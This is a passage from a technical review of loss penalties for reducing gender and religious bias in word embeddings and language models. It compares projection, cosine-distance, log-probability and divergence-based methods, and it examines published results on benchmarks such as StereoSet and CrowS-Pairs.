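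Lauscher and colleagues ran a second test on flowers and insects. They concede in a footnote that one may want insects to be as good or bad as flowers while keeping the two distinguishable. The same surely applies to physics and poetry.

In the fastText gender test, the distance loss worked better on explicit bias and projection worked better on implicit bias, but this pattern holds less well elsewhere. On GloVe vectors, DebiasNet reduced the gender association from 1.28 to 0.83, only slightly more than projection, which reduced it to 0.95. On CBOW vectors, which showed no significant association before debiasing, projection gave a slightly lower result than DebiasNet (0.38 against 0.45). For flowers and insects in fastText, projection reduced the effect from 1.67 to 0.08, so it removed the explicit bias as well. Even on the fastText gender vectors, a second measure of explicit bias reverses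 the ranking. It correlates the average science word's similarities to the gender terms with those of the average art word, so a higher score means less bias. The score rose from 73.5 to 79.1 with DebiasNet and to 84.7 with projection.

Still, the two methods often fail in different places, so Lauscher and colleagues combined them, running DebiasNet first and projecting afterwards. On all three embeddings, the combination left no significant gender association and reduced clustering to between 59 and 66 per cent. However, it did not undo DebiasNet's damage to word similarity, as the last row of the table shows. They got a milder result by projecting first and then averaging the embedding with a rotated copy of itself that roughly aligns science with art words. With fastText, this left an insignificant association of 0.57, clustering of 60.1 per cent and a SimLex score of 36.4.

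A network of this kind can also overcorrect. Lauscher and colleagues mapped the vectors of six other languages into the English space and applied the English-trained DebiasNet to them. The Italian vectors went from almost no association between science and men (0.10) to a strong one between science and women (−1.05), because the network applied a correction learned from English to vectors that did not need one. A penalty inside a language model is less likely to overcorrect, since it recomputes the gap from the model's own vectors at every step and has no effect once the gap is zero.

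### The version for language models

Barikeri and colleagues apply the idea wherever a stereotype of the minoritised group, such as "dangerous", occurs in the training text. At that position they add

L_ADD = Σ_(t₁,t₂)∈P | cos(t₁, a) − cos(t₂, a) |

to the language-modelling loss. P is the list of paired terms, t₁ and t₂ are the output embeddings of a pair, and a is the hidden state after the model has read the attribute term. Suppose that after "dangerous" the hidden state has a cosine of 0.30 with "muslim" and 0.22 with "christian". That pair then adds 0.08 to the penalty. The other four pairs on the list for this bias, such as "islam" and "christianity", add their own gaps, whichever group the sentence mentions.

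Here the target terms are the groups again, but the loss uses matched pairs instead of DebiasNet's full set of combinations, and an absolute value instead of a square. There is no L_R either. Instead, the language-modelling loss discourages the model from giving "muslim" and "christian" the same output embedding, because the model could then no longer predict which of them comes next in a sentence about Ramadan. This preserves whatever matters for predicting the training text, but does not necessarily keep vectors near their originals, as L_R is meant to do.

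Because the hidden state at "dangerous" depends on the rest of the sentence, the penalty has a side effect that Barikeri and colleagues do not discuss. After "that Muslim is dangerous", the rest of a real comment is more likely to mention Muslims again than Christians, because people stay on topic. The penalty discourages the model from using this information at that position, as well as from using any stereotype.

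The penalty also acts directly on only one side of the association. Equal cosines at "dangerous" make the groups' probabilities of being mentioned next more equal. But the probability that "dangerous" follows "Muslims are" depends on the hidden state after "are" and the output embedding of "dangerous", and neither appears in the formula. The penalty can change that probability only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share. This limitation matters to developers who worry mainly about what a model writes about a group it has just named.

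A word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces has no single vector, so Barikeri and colleagues average the vectors of its pieces, for both target and attribute terms. If the tokeniser split "islamism" into "islam" and "ism", t₁ would be the average of two output embeddings. For a split attribute term, a is the average of the hidden states at its pieces, including states computed when the model has processed only part of the word. However, the model never uses the averaged output embedding to score anything. It generates "islamism" by producing "islam" and then, from a new hidden state, "ism", so a cosine with the average is only a rough guide to how likely the whole word is.

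### More than two groups

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *More than Minorities and Majorities*, extend the formula to several groups, such as Christians, Buddhists, Hindus and Jews, by summing the same absolute difference over every pair. They tested it on DialoGPT using two measures of bias, both ideally zero. The first is an F-statistic, which compares the variation in perplexity between versions of a sentence about different groups with the variation within each group. The second is the average absolute t-value across all pairs of groups. For gender, the penalty reduced F from 2.46 to 0.02 and the average t-value from 2.47 to 0.14, the best result of the four methods they tried. For sexual orientation, F fell from 1.91 to 0.72, but the average t-value rose from 1.27 to 3.03. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such increases come from overcorrection, which reverses the order of some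 pairs of groups.

Applying the penalty to more groups also helped with groups it did not cover. F was measured across all the religions in the data, including Muslims and atheists, whom the penalty had left out. F fell from 4.28 to 0.70 when the penalty covered several groups, but only to 3.91 when it covered a single pair.

With the age version of the penalty, accuracy fell from 94.72 to 52.42 per cent and the F1 score from 94.58 to 68.79 on a dialogue task in which the model decides, for many possible details of a booking, whether the user has asked for them. A classifier that always answers yes would get almost exactly these scores if 52.42 per cent of the correct answers were yes. So the fine-tuning for this task probably failed outright, which is a different problem from a gradual loss of language ability and might not happen again in a second run. Zhao and colleagues speculate instead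 that the method is "too violent" for age bias.

*SANER* (2024) applies the equal-distance idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", it creates a female and a male version and trains the vector of a neutralised caption to be equally similar to both. Its loss is the standard deviation of the similarities, which for two groups is half their absolute difference. *ADEPT* (2022) turns each group's distances to a shared set of neutral words into a distribution and penalises differences between the groups' distributions. Like DebiasNet, it adds a term that keeps the model's hidden states near the originals.

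Kaneko and Bollegala's *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021) has the same two-part design but a stricter aim. Its debiasing loss acts on the inner product between the vectors of an occupation and a gendered word, to remove any information about "she" or "he" from "nurse". The distance penalty only requires "nurse" to be equally close to both.

### Penalties that pull the groups together

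Under the distance penalty, the vectors for "muslim" and "christian" can still differ in any way that doesn't affect their similarity to a stereotyped word. Other embedding penalties make the representations of the groups themselves more alike. Papers often describe both as minimising a distance between embeddings, but the second constraint is much stricter.

The crudest version penalises the distance between the vectors of paired terms such as "he" and "she" or "monk" and "nun". FairLangProc, a Python library of bias-reduction methods, includes a penalty of this type, but its published code adds up the coordinate differences between two vectors and then squares the sum. A squared distance would square each difference before adding. If two vectors differ only by +3 in one coordinate and −3 in another, their squared distance is 18, but the library's penalty is zero.

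In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) apply the idea to whole prefixes. They had noticed that GPT-2 continued "My friend is a baker, and we" more positively than the same sentence about an accountant. Ideally, a penalty would compare the sentiment of many continuations of each prefix, but generating them at every training step would take far too much computation, so the method compares the hidden states from which the model generates them. When the training text reaches a word such as "accountant", the method swaps in another occupation, runs the model on both prefixes, and averages the vectors of the last two layers for each. The penalty is one minus the cosine between the two averages.

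Huang and colleagues tested the penalty on two transformers of roughly GPT-2's size, one trained on news and one on Wikipedia. Sentiment bias fell, usually further with a larger penalty weight. For the news model with occupations, raising the weight from zero to 10 hardly changed perplexity, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 overall and from 18.0 to 17.9 on articles that contain the occupation words. But the share of continuations that were semantically similar to their prompt dropped from 17.9 to 7.3 per cent, and the share that mentioned the occupation dropped from 9.9 to 2.2 per cent. The model had become fairer partly because its output depended less on the prompt. Huang and colleagues had warned that the penalty could be too strong in this way, because it makes all predictions after the two words similar, including those that ought to differ.

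The second penalty passes both hidden states through a small sentiment classifier and compares only the classifier's features. In principle, this lets the model retain other information about accountants. This version did preserve more relevance at similar levels of fairness, but relevance still fell as fairness improved. At the largest weight, only 2.4 per cent of the news model's continuations mentioned the occupation. Human raters confirmed the gain in fairness on a small sample, where the sentiment gap between continuations about a designer and an accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056 with this penalty.

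Newer methods compare outputs instead of hidden states. Lan and colleagues minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average divergence of each prompt's next-token distribution from the mean of them all. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to equalise the expected rewards for two prompts that differ in the group. Its roughly 2,500 prompt pairs are labelled by whether the demographic detail changes what a correct answer requires, and the method equalises rewards only where it doesn't, a filter that Huang and colleagues' penalty lacks.

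### FineDeb: matching differences

Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues (2023), in *FineDeb*, work with pairs of sentences such as "all Muslims are criminals" and "all Christians are criminals", and with BERT, which produces one vector for the sentence and one for each token. They describe their objective as minimising the distance between the embeddings of target words. The formula is more subtle:

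L = D(S₁ − S₂, W₁ − W₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the sentence vectors, W₁ and W₂ are the vectors of the target words, and D is the mean squared error. The loss is zero when S₁ − S₂ = W₁ − W₂, or equivalently, when S₁ − W₁ = S₂ − W₂. Subtracting the target word's vector from the sentence vector then gives the same result for both groups. The two target words need not move closer together, although making all the vectors identical would also give zero loss.

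FineDeb trains on this debiasing loss and the language-modelling loss in separate phases. The first phase uses the debiasing loss alone, with no term to keep the vectors near their original values. The second phase freezes everything except the output layer, which it trains on news text, so language modelling cannot undo the changes to the vectors.

The StereoSet benchmark's stereotype score measures how often a model rates a stereotyped word as more likely than an anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50. Its language score measures how often the model rates a sensible word as more likely than an unrelated one. FineDeb brought the stereotype score from 59.70 to 50.39 for religion and from 57.03 to 50.82 for race, closer to 50 than any of the five established methods in the comparison. However, the language score for religion fell from 84.17 to 74.10. Some of the improvement may therefore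 come from the model becoming worse at telling words apart, since random choices would also give a stereotype score of 50.

Results on other measures are less favourable. On a sentence-level version of the association test, the average effect for religion rose from 0.49 to 0.67, and for race it stayed at 0.62. On CrowS-Pairs, the religion score fell from 62.86 to 44.76, overshooting the neutral value of 50, while the race score worsened from 62.33 to 65.24. Saravanan and colleagues think the loss may have distorted the embeddings. They consider the method suitable where a person will correct the text anyway, because people spot clumsy language more easily than bias.

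### Evening out how well the model knows each word

Neural collapse is a pattern that researchers have observed late in the training of classifiers: the average hidden state for each class lines up with the weight vector the network uses to recognise that class. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, and its weight vectors are the output embeddings. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, compared three debiased versions of BERT with the original and found that, for gendered words, this alignment had become more even in all three. They then made evenness the goal. For each gendered word c, let w_c be its output embedding, μ_c the mean hidden state at positions where c is the correct word, and μ the mean of all the μ_c. Their penalty is

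L = std_c [ cos(w_c, μ_c − μ) ]

This is the standard deviation of the alignment across a list of 425 male and female words. It is zero when every word is aligned equally well, even if "he" and "she" are far apart. Plots of the trained model's outputs show "mother", "father", "herself" and "himself" more clearly separated than before.

The penalty's formula contains no stereotyped word, so it isn't obvious why the penalty should reduce stereotyping, and the evidence for a link is mainly the correlation in those three models. Perhaps an uneven alignment gives the better-learned words an advantage when the context leaves the gender open. Adding the penalty to each of the three debiasing methods brought StereoSet's gender score modestly closer to 50, from 56.92 to 55.38 for the best method and from 58.30 to 57.89 for the weakest. Used alone, the penalty lowered the gender score from 58.65 to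 57.23 and raised the language score from 72.85 to 75.43.

Xu and colleagues also tested the models on WinoBias, which checks whether a model links a pronoun to the right occupation. In the more affected of its two sentence types, the best method reduced the gap between scores on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 23.73 to 16.93 points. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from the score on stereotyped sentences falling from 84.93 to 81.08, and the rest from the score on anti-stereotyped sentences rising from 61.21 to 64.15. Scores for general language understanding mostly stayed within about a point of those for the same models without the penalty, although the best method dropped from 64.3 to 60.7 per cent on one inference task.

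## The log-probability penalty: predicting paired terms equally often

The projection and distance penalties affect predictions only by changing vectors, but Qian and colleagues penalised the predictions directly. At every position in the training text, their loss compares the probability of each female word with that of its male counterpart and grows with the ratio between them.

### The loss

For a list of G pairs (f_i, m_i), such as "she" and "he" or "actress" and "actor", the penalty at position t is

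L_B(t) = (1/G) Σ_i | log [ P_t(f_i) / P_t(m_i) ] |

where P_t is the model's distribution over the next word. If "she" is four times as probable as "he", the pair adds log 4, or 1.39, to the sum, and it adds the same if "he" is four times as probable as "she". Equal probabilities add nothing. The training objective adds λL_B to the language-modelling loss at every position.

Raising both scores of a pair by the same amount leaves the ratio of their probabilities, and so the penalty, unchanged. The penalty therefore does not interfere with the choice of topic. Suppose that in some context the training text continues with "actor" 4 per cent of the time, "actress" 1 per cent, "congressman" 0.8 per cent and "congresswoman" 0.2 per cent. The penalty is zero for both pairs if the model predicts 2.5 per cent for each acting word and 0.5 per cent for each Congress word. Other totals, split equally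 within each pair, would also give zero, but the language-modelling loss is lowest when each pair keeps its combined share of 5 per cent for acting and 1 per cent for Congress.

Dividing by G makes the penalty weak for any one pair at any one position. Suppose a model can choose its scores freely in every context, and the two words of a pair follow a given context with frequencies a and b. If the words start with equal scores, widening the gap between them lowers the language-modelling loss at a rate of |a − b|/2 and raises the penalty at a rate of λ/G. The model therefore does best by giving the words equal probabilities if a and b differ by less than 2λ/G. If a and b differ by more, the best probabilities differ by |a − b| − 2λ/G.

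Qian and colleagues' list has 223 pairs, so at λ = 1 this threshold is 0.9 percentage points. If "she" follows a context 40 per cent of the time and "he" 5 per cent, the ideal model narrows the gap only from 35 points to 34.1. The probabilities of "congresswoman" and "congressman" hardly ever differ by as much as 0.9 points, so the ideal model makes them equal in almost every context. A real network shares its parameters between contexts and will not follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation helps to explain some of the results below.

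### The Daily Mail experiment

Qian and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on a random 5 per cent of 219,506 Daily Mail articles, a sample of about 8.25 million tokens. They initialised the word embeddings with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They trained one model without a penalty and others with λ between 0.01 and 2. For comparison, they also trained models with counterfactual data augmentation and with Bordia and Bowman's projection penalty, using the best weight they could find for that penalty.

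Qian and colleagues then had each model generate 10,000 documents of 500 words and counted how often each neutral word appeared near male words and near female words. The co-occurrence score is the average absolute log ratio of the two counts. A conditional version first divides each count by the total number of words of that gender, so a text does not score as biased just because it mentions men more often.

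They also tested the models on templates. They compared the probabilities of "woman" and "man", and of every other pair on the list, after "The doctor is a". In the other direction, they compared the probability of "doctor" after "She is a" with its probability after "He is a". They also measured whether the embedding of each occupation was closer to the male or the female word of each pair.

| | Co-occurrence | Conditional co-occurrence | Male words per female word | Gendered word given occupation | Occupation given gendered word | Embedding bias | Perplexity |
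|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 0.528 | 117.8 |
| Projection penalty | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.028 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 0.373 | 114.4 |
| Augmentation | 0.208 | 0.149 | 1.037 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 0.268 | 118.0 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 1.445 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 0.077 | 118.6 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 1.463 | 0.013 | 2.3 | 0.018 | 118.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 1.252 | 0.000 | 1.2 | 0.006 | 120.3 |
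| λ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.049 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 121.0 |
| λ = 2 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 1.020 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 123.2 |
| λ = 0.5 and augmentation | 0.205 | 0.145 | 1.012 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.000 | 118.0 |

At λ = 1, the bias in gendered words given an occupation is zero to three decimal places. The bias in occupations given a gendered word falls by 99.0 per cent and the embedding bias by 99.6 per cent. The paper's text gives 98.52 and 98.98 per cent for these two reductions, which do not match its table. The co-occurrence scores fall by 59 and 46 per cent, and perplexity rises by about three points.

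The figure of 97.8 cannot be the average log ratio that the printed formula defines, because an occupation would then typically be e^97.8 times as probable after one gendered word as after the other. If Qian and colleagues summed the pairs without dividing by 223, the average would be 0.44, a ratio of about 1.55, which is plausible. If they calculated all the rows in the same way, the relative changes in this column are still informative.

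The projection penalty made both template scores and the conditional co-occurrence score worse than they were with no penalty. It reduced embedding bias, the measure closest to what it penalises, but by less than augmentation did. Its only good result was a lower perplexity than the unpenalised model, so it seems to have acted as a mild regulariser.

Augmentation is the stronger alternative to the log-probability penalty. In generated text it did slightly better than the penalty at λ = 1, with almost no loss in perplexity, but on the templates it removed only about half of the bias. Qian and colleagues conclude that changing the data is not enough and that a model needs some constraint during training. Part of the reason may be that many of the 223 pairs are rare. Augmentation teaches the model about "congresswoman" only through the few sentences where "congresswoman" or "congressman" appears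 or has some probability of appearing, whereas the penalty compares the two words directly at all 8.25 million positions.

When the penalty is combined with augmentation at λ = 0.5, every bias score is as low as or lower than with any other setting in the table, and perplexity is 118.0, compared with 120.3 for the penalty alone. This makes sense because the language-modelling loss on augmented text already moves paired terms towards equal probabilities in neutral contexts, so it no longer works against the penalty there. Qian and colleagues report a single figure for each setting and no spread across runs, so small differences, like those between λ = 1 and λ = 2 in the generated text, are probably noise.

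### How much the template scores prove

The score for gendered words given an occupation is the same measure as the penalty: the average absolute log ratio over the same list of pairs, calculated at the position after "The doctor is a". A score of zero shows that the optimiser succeeded and that the result carries over from news sentences to short templates, but it is not independent evidence of less stereotyping. The score is also hardly a fair way to rank the projection penalty or augmentation.

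The generated text is a better test, and reducing its bias takes a much larger penalty weight. At λ = 0.1, both template scores fell by about 98 per cent or more, but the co-occurrence score fell by only 14 per cent and the conditional score by 26 per cent. The generated text still had 1.46 male words for every female word, slightly more than without a penalty.

The threshold of 2λ/G may explain this. At λ = 0.1 it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is enough to equalise rare pairs but has little effect on "she" and "he". The template scores weight every pair equally, so a model can score close to zero once it treats the two words alike in a couple of hundred pairs such as "baroness" and "baron". In running text, a handful of common words account for most uses of gendered words.

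The score for occupations given a gendered word also fell by 99 per cent, but this fall needs a different explanation. The penalty contains no occupation words, so it does not compare P("doctor") after "She is a" with P("doctor") after "He is a".

### Why the embeddings changed as well

The penalty probably causes both this and the fall in embedding bias by giving the two words of a pair nearly identical embeddings. The log ratio for a pair is the difference between the two words' scores, h · (e_f − e_m), where h is the hidden state and e_f and e_m are the output embeddings. It is zero at every position only if e_f − e_m is perpendicular to every hidden state that the text produces. Millions of hidden states will usually point in enough directions that this is possible only when e_f = e_m.

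Language models of this kind often use one table for both input and output embeddings, which is possible here because both have 300 dimensions. Qian and colleagues do not say whether their model did. If it did, two words with the same output embedding also have the same input embedding, so "doctor" is equally probable after either. With separate tables the effect would be weaker, but the penalty would still affect the input embeddings through the hidden state and discourage the model from carrying gender information forward.

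Qian and colleagues count the lower embedding bias as an advantage of their loss, which uses no geometric definition of bias but still did better than the projection penalty, which uses one. But their measure compares the distance from "nurse" to the male word with the distance from "nurse" to the female word. If these two words share a vector, the difference is zero wherever "nurse" is. A low score could therefore mean either that the model no longer connects nurses with women or that it no longer distinguishes the two words. Perplexity would not reveal much of this lost distinction either, because most of the 223 pairs are too rare to affect an average over all tokens.

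For future work, they suggest a loss that uses context to penalise only biased mentions of gendered words. Their current loss also leaves out words such as "pregnant", which are associated with a gender but have no counterpart to compare them with.

### Applying the penalty only where a target term occurs

Barikeri and colleagues adapted the loss to other groups and made it more selective. Their version acts only where the next word in the training text is a target term t, and it averages over the pairs that contain t:

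L_LMD = (1/|P_t|) Σ_(t₁,t₂)∈P_t | log [ P(t₁) / P(t₂) ] |

When the next word is "muslim", P_t contains one pair, "muslim" and "christian". When it is "christianity", P_t contains two, because the list pairs that word with both "islam" and "islamism". The penalty uses probabilities computed over a reduced vocabulary that contains only the paired terms. For single-token words, this does not change the ratio of a pair's probabilities, which depends only on the two words' scores.

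This version applies at far fewer positions than the original but is much stricter where it applies. The original spreads its weight over 223 pairs at every position, while this one concentrates it on the one or two pairs that contain the next word. For a term with a single counterpart, the calculation above now gives the two terms equal probabilities in every context once the penalty weight is at least half the weight of the language-modelling loss, even when the context makes clear which term should follow. After "he kissed his", a model that minimised this loss would predict "husband" as often as "wife".

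The choice of positions also weakens the penalty's link to stereotypes. In "that Muslim is dangerous", the penalty acts on the prediction after "that", so it equalises how often the model mentions Muslims and Christians before any stereotype appears. It affects the association with "dangerous" only if that word comes first, as in "the dangerous ones are Muslims". Such phrases are probably less common, because Barikeri and colleagues collected their data by searching for a target term with a form of "to be", such as "jews are", together with a stereotype. The original loss also applies at every position after "nurse" or "doctor", so it does not have this gap.

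### From ratios to whole distributions

Later work replaces the absolute log ratio with a divergence between probability distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. To apply it to one pair, rescale the probabilities of "she" and "he" so that they add up to one, and let q be an even split. If r is the log ratio of the two probabilities, the divergence works out as

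KL(q‖p) = log cosh(r/2)

This is close to r²/8 when r is near zero and to |r|/2 − log 2 when |r| is large. For strongly unequal pairs, it therefore behaves like half the old penalty, but its gradient shrinks as the pair approaches equality, unlike that of an absolute value. If "she" has 60 per cent of the pair's probability, the gradient with respect to r is 0.1, and it can never exceed 0.5.

A divergence also extends to three or more groups, and q need not be an even split. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, used both an even split and the actual shares of men and women in US occupations. They combined 11 pairs of gendered words into one male and one female share for each occupation, so the loss constrains these totals and not each pair. They also tested on occupations and templates unseen in training, which makes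 their evaluation somewhat less circular than that of Qian and colleagues.

For BERT-base, training towards an even split cut the average divergence from 0.096 to 0.0004, while the language-modelling loss on Wikipedia text rose by 2.4 per cent. Training towards the real shares was less effective, cutting the divergence from 0.136 to 0.045 and raising the loss by 7.1 per cent even with an extra language-modelling term.

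Shrestha and Srinivasan found almost no deviation from an even split in instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen models before any debiasing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was 0.0008. This may be due more to the score than to the models, because for these models they compare the loss of whole sentences. If that loss is an average over tokens, as is common, changing one gendered word moves it only slightly, and every occupation comes out near 50–50. The divergence from the real shares fits this explanation, as it was 0.181 for male-dominated occupations, 0.114 for female-dominated ones and only 0.001 for balanced ones. Fine-tuning towards the real shares reduced the overall divergence from them from 0.118 to 0.051 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.5 to 12.6.

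### Auto-Debias: searching for the prompts that reveal most bias

All the losses above compare the probabilities of group words. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) instead penalises differences in what the model predicts about each group. It uses masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence. The model should give "manager", "receptionist" and other stereotyped words the same probabilities in "she has a job as ___" as in "he has a job as ___". The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions over a list of such words.

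The penalty needs prompts, which are slow to write by hand, so Guo and colleagues search for them automatically. The search places each of the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia between a target term and a blank, measures how far the predictions for the two groups diverge, and keeps the 100 words with the largest divergence. It then tries every possible next word after each of these and repeats the selection, up to a length of five words. One pass of fine-tuning minimises the divergence on the resulting 500 prompts.

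The prompts are strings of words that don't form sentences, such as "professional domestic central victoria" and "united former feature right and" for BERT. They contain words related to stereotypes, such as "professional", but it is unclear whether a correction learned on such strings carries over to real text.

The penalty reduced measured gender bias on benchmarks to some extent. The average effect on sentence-level association tests for gender fell from 0.35 to 0.14 for BERT and from 0.67 to 0.20 for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, BERT improved from 57.63 to 54.92 and RoBERTa from 54.96 to 49.77, while ALBERT, a smaller related model, overcorrected from 56.87 to 47.86. Scores for general language understanding mostly stayed the same, although RoBERTa dropped from 0.52 to 0.46 at recognising grammatical sentences.

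Auto-Debias has no language-modelling term, and Guo and colleagues warn that more training steps, prompts or target words can bring the association score close to zero but damage language ability. *BiasEdit* (2025), which trains small networks to edit a model's weights, gives an idea of how large that damage can be. Without the loss that preserves the model's other predictions, GPT-2 medium's language score dropped by 52 to 62 points, depending on the type of bias. With that loss included, it dropped by 2 to 9 points, and the stereotype scores were about as good as without it.

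Results from other groups are mixed. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, Auto-Debias worsened BERT's race score on CrowS-Pairs from 58.12 to 65.05. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, applied Auto-Debias to gender bias in English and Maltese models. For English BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score improved from 60.50 to 54.05, but the association effect grew from 0.620 to 0.772. The opposite happened with multilingual BERT, whose CrowS-Pairs score worsened from 52.53 to 57.36 while its association effect shrank from 1.030 to 0.828. For the Maltese models, Galea and Borg judged augmentation the best method overall, even though about a quarter of the swapped sentences they checked had grammatical errors.

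Lan and colleagues' own method keeps the Jensen–Shannon loss but replaces the search with readable prompts, such as one about a young woman who often appears in a hospital, with her job left blank. The model itself supplies the group words for these prompts. The method also worked on a larger model, Llama-2, whose race score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 67.60 to 55.64 and whose gender score on StereoSet fell from 70.60 to 55.45. BERT's race score still overshot the unbiased value of 50 slightly, falling from 58.12 to 47.48.

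### Combining several probability losses

*A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models* (Wang and Demberg, 2024) combines both directions in one objective. Wang and Demberg argue that the loss of Qian and colleagues is too coarse because it penalises the model even when the context specifies the gender. Their example is "The little girl is actually a famous", where "actress" should be more probable than "actor".

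Their remedy is to apply the equalising loss at a position only if the preceding words include a stereotyped word and no gendered one. The loss applies after "The nurse said that" but not after "The woman said that". This filter is a crude form of the context-aware loss that Qian and colleagues had proposed. It depends entirely on word lists, so a name such as "Margaret" would not switch the penalty off.

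The full objective has four parts:

- The ordinary language-modelling loss, on text with counterfactual augmentation.
- A neutralisation loss, which is the Jensen–Shannon loss of Auto-Debias on natural sentences instead of searched prompts.
- The filtered equalising loss, as a divergence from an even split for each pair.
- A sequence-level loss, which pushes the model to give a whole sentence and its gender-swapped version equal probability.

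Wang and Demberg trained on 13,995 sentence pairs from news commentary. They used prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains only extra vectors that the layers process as if they came from ten additional tokens at the start of the text. For GPT-2 small, this meant about 15 million trainable numbers, 12 per cent of the model's size.

The StereoSet stereotype score for single sentences fell from 62.65 to 55.68, while the language score hardly changed (92.01 to 91.39). CrowS-Pairs improved from 56.87 to 51.53. When the components were added one at a time, augmented text lowered the StereoSet stereotype score to 60.98, and the neutralisation loss, which builds on Auto-Debias, then lowered it only to 60.85. The filtered equalising loss, which builds on Qian and colleagues' penalty, had the largest effect, lowering the score to 57.35, and the sequence-level loss accounted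 for the rest of the drop. Leaving out the neutralisation loss still made the complete system worse.

Updating all the weights with the same four losses gave poorer results. The StereoSet score was 61.62, and the CrowS-Pairs score overshot the target of 50, falling to 46.18. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.2 to 63.8 with full fine-tuning and to 46.8 with the prefix. Wang and Demberg reasonably attribute part of this to the difference between news and Wikipedia, but even the prefix's increase of more than half is hard to dismiss.

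They also read 100 sentences that the debiased model had written. Occupational stereotypes had almost disappeared, but sentences about women still mentioned husbands more often than sentences about men mentioned wives, a pattern that no list of paired words captures. Twelve sentences had errors such as "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign", compared with seven from the original model. The filter is meant to preserve this kind of agreement, and it removes the direct pressure at such positions. But the same prefix influences every prediction, so what it learns in neutral contexts can affect predictions in gendered ones.

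Wang and Demberg reused the GPT-2 small settings on larger models. The StereoSet score for single sentences fell from 68.70 to 56.50 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and from 69.07 to 61.18 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The Llama-2 results varied a lot between training runs, and the worst of these models performed almost at random. Wang and Demberg think longer training and new penalty weights would help.

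## What the three penalties share and where they part

One penalty measures a ratio of probabilities, another a difference between cosines, and the third a component along a direction. But for a single pair of one-token words, all three are the same number on different scales. This result is derived from the definitions that Barikeri and colleagues give for their versions of the penalties, not from experiments. It does not cover Bordia and Bowman's penalty on the embedding table, which involves no hidden state.

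### One number on three scales

Let e₁ and e₂ be the output embeddings of the two words and h the hidden state. Softmax divides by the same sum for both words, so the sum cancels and only the difference between their scores remains:

log [ P(word 1) / P(word 2) ] = h · e₁ − h · e₂ = h · (e₁ − e₂)

Call this number r. The log-probability penalty for the pair is |r|.

A single pair gives one bias direction, e₁ − e₂ divided by its length. The projection penalty is the size of h's component along that direction, |r| / ‖e₁ − e₂‖.

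A cosine is a dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. If e₁ and e₂ both have length ℓ, the distance penalty is therefore |r| / (‖h‖ ℓ).

With one pair and output embeddings of equal length, all three penalties are zero for the same hidden states, those at right angles to e₁ − e₂. This restriction is mild because it removes only one of the 768 dimensions of the small DialoGPT model's hidden state.

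In models that add a constant to each token's score, the log ratio is r plus the difference between the two tokens' constants. The distance and projection penalties leave out this difference. GPT-2 and its variant DialoGPT have no such constants.

### A worked example

Take two-dimensional vectors, with e_she = (−1, 2), e_he = (1, 2) and h = (−0.5, 1). The scores are 2.5 for "she" and 1.5 for "he", so r = 1 and "she" is 2.7 times as probable. The embeddings differ by a vector of length 2, which makes the projection penalty 0.5. The cosines are 1.0 and 0.6, which makes the distance penalty 0.4. The other rows of the table change one or two things at a time:

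| | Log-probability | Distance | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| h halved | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| e_she = (−0.5, 2), e_he = (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| e_he = (1, 3) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| e_he = (1, 3), h = (−0.07, 1) | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| (0, 2) subtracted from both embeddings | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

Halving the hidden state h without changing its direction halves the log-probability and projection penalties. A model can therefore lower these two penalties by shrinking h, but not the distance penalty. However, halving h also halves the score of every token in the vocabulary, which makes all predictions less certain. DialoGPT can also do little to shrink an individual hidden state, because GPT-2 models rescale each one to a standard length just before the output layer and then multiply its coordinates by learned factors.

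In the third row, the two embeddings are closer together. This lowers the log-probability and distance penalties, but the projection penalty stays at 0.5 because it depends on the direction of the difference between the embeddings, which has not changed.

In the fourth and fifth rows, the word vectors have different lengths. With e_he = (1, 3) and the original h, both words score 2.5 and are equally probable, but the cosine with h is 1.0 for "she" and 0.71 for "he". Changing h to (−0.07, 1) makes the cosines equal, but "he" is then 2.4 times as probable as "she". In general, if both cosines equal c, the log ratio of the probabilities is ‖h‖ · c · (‖e₁‖ − ‖e₂‖), so the word with the longer vector is more probable when c is positive.

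In real models, output vectors do vary in length. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots their length against word frequency for OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, at an early stage of training. Length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. If "christian" and "muslim" differ in frequency, a distance penalty of zero probably still leaves one more likely than the other.

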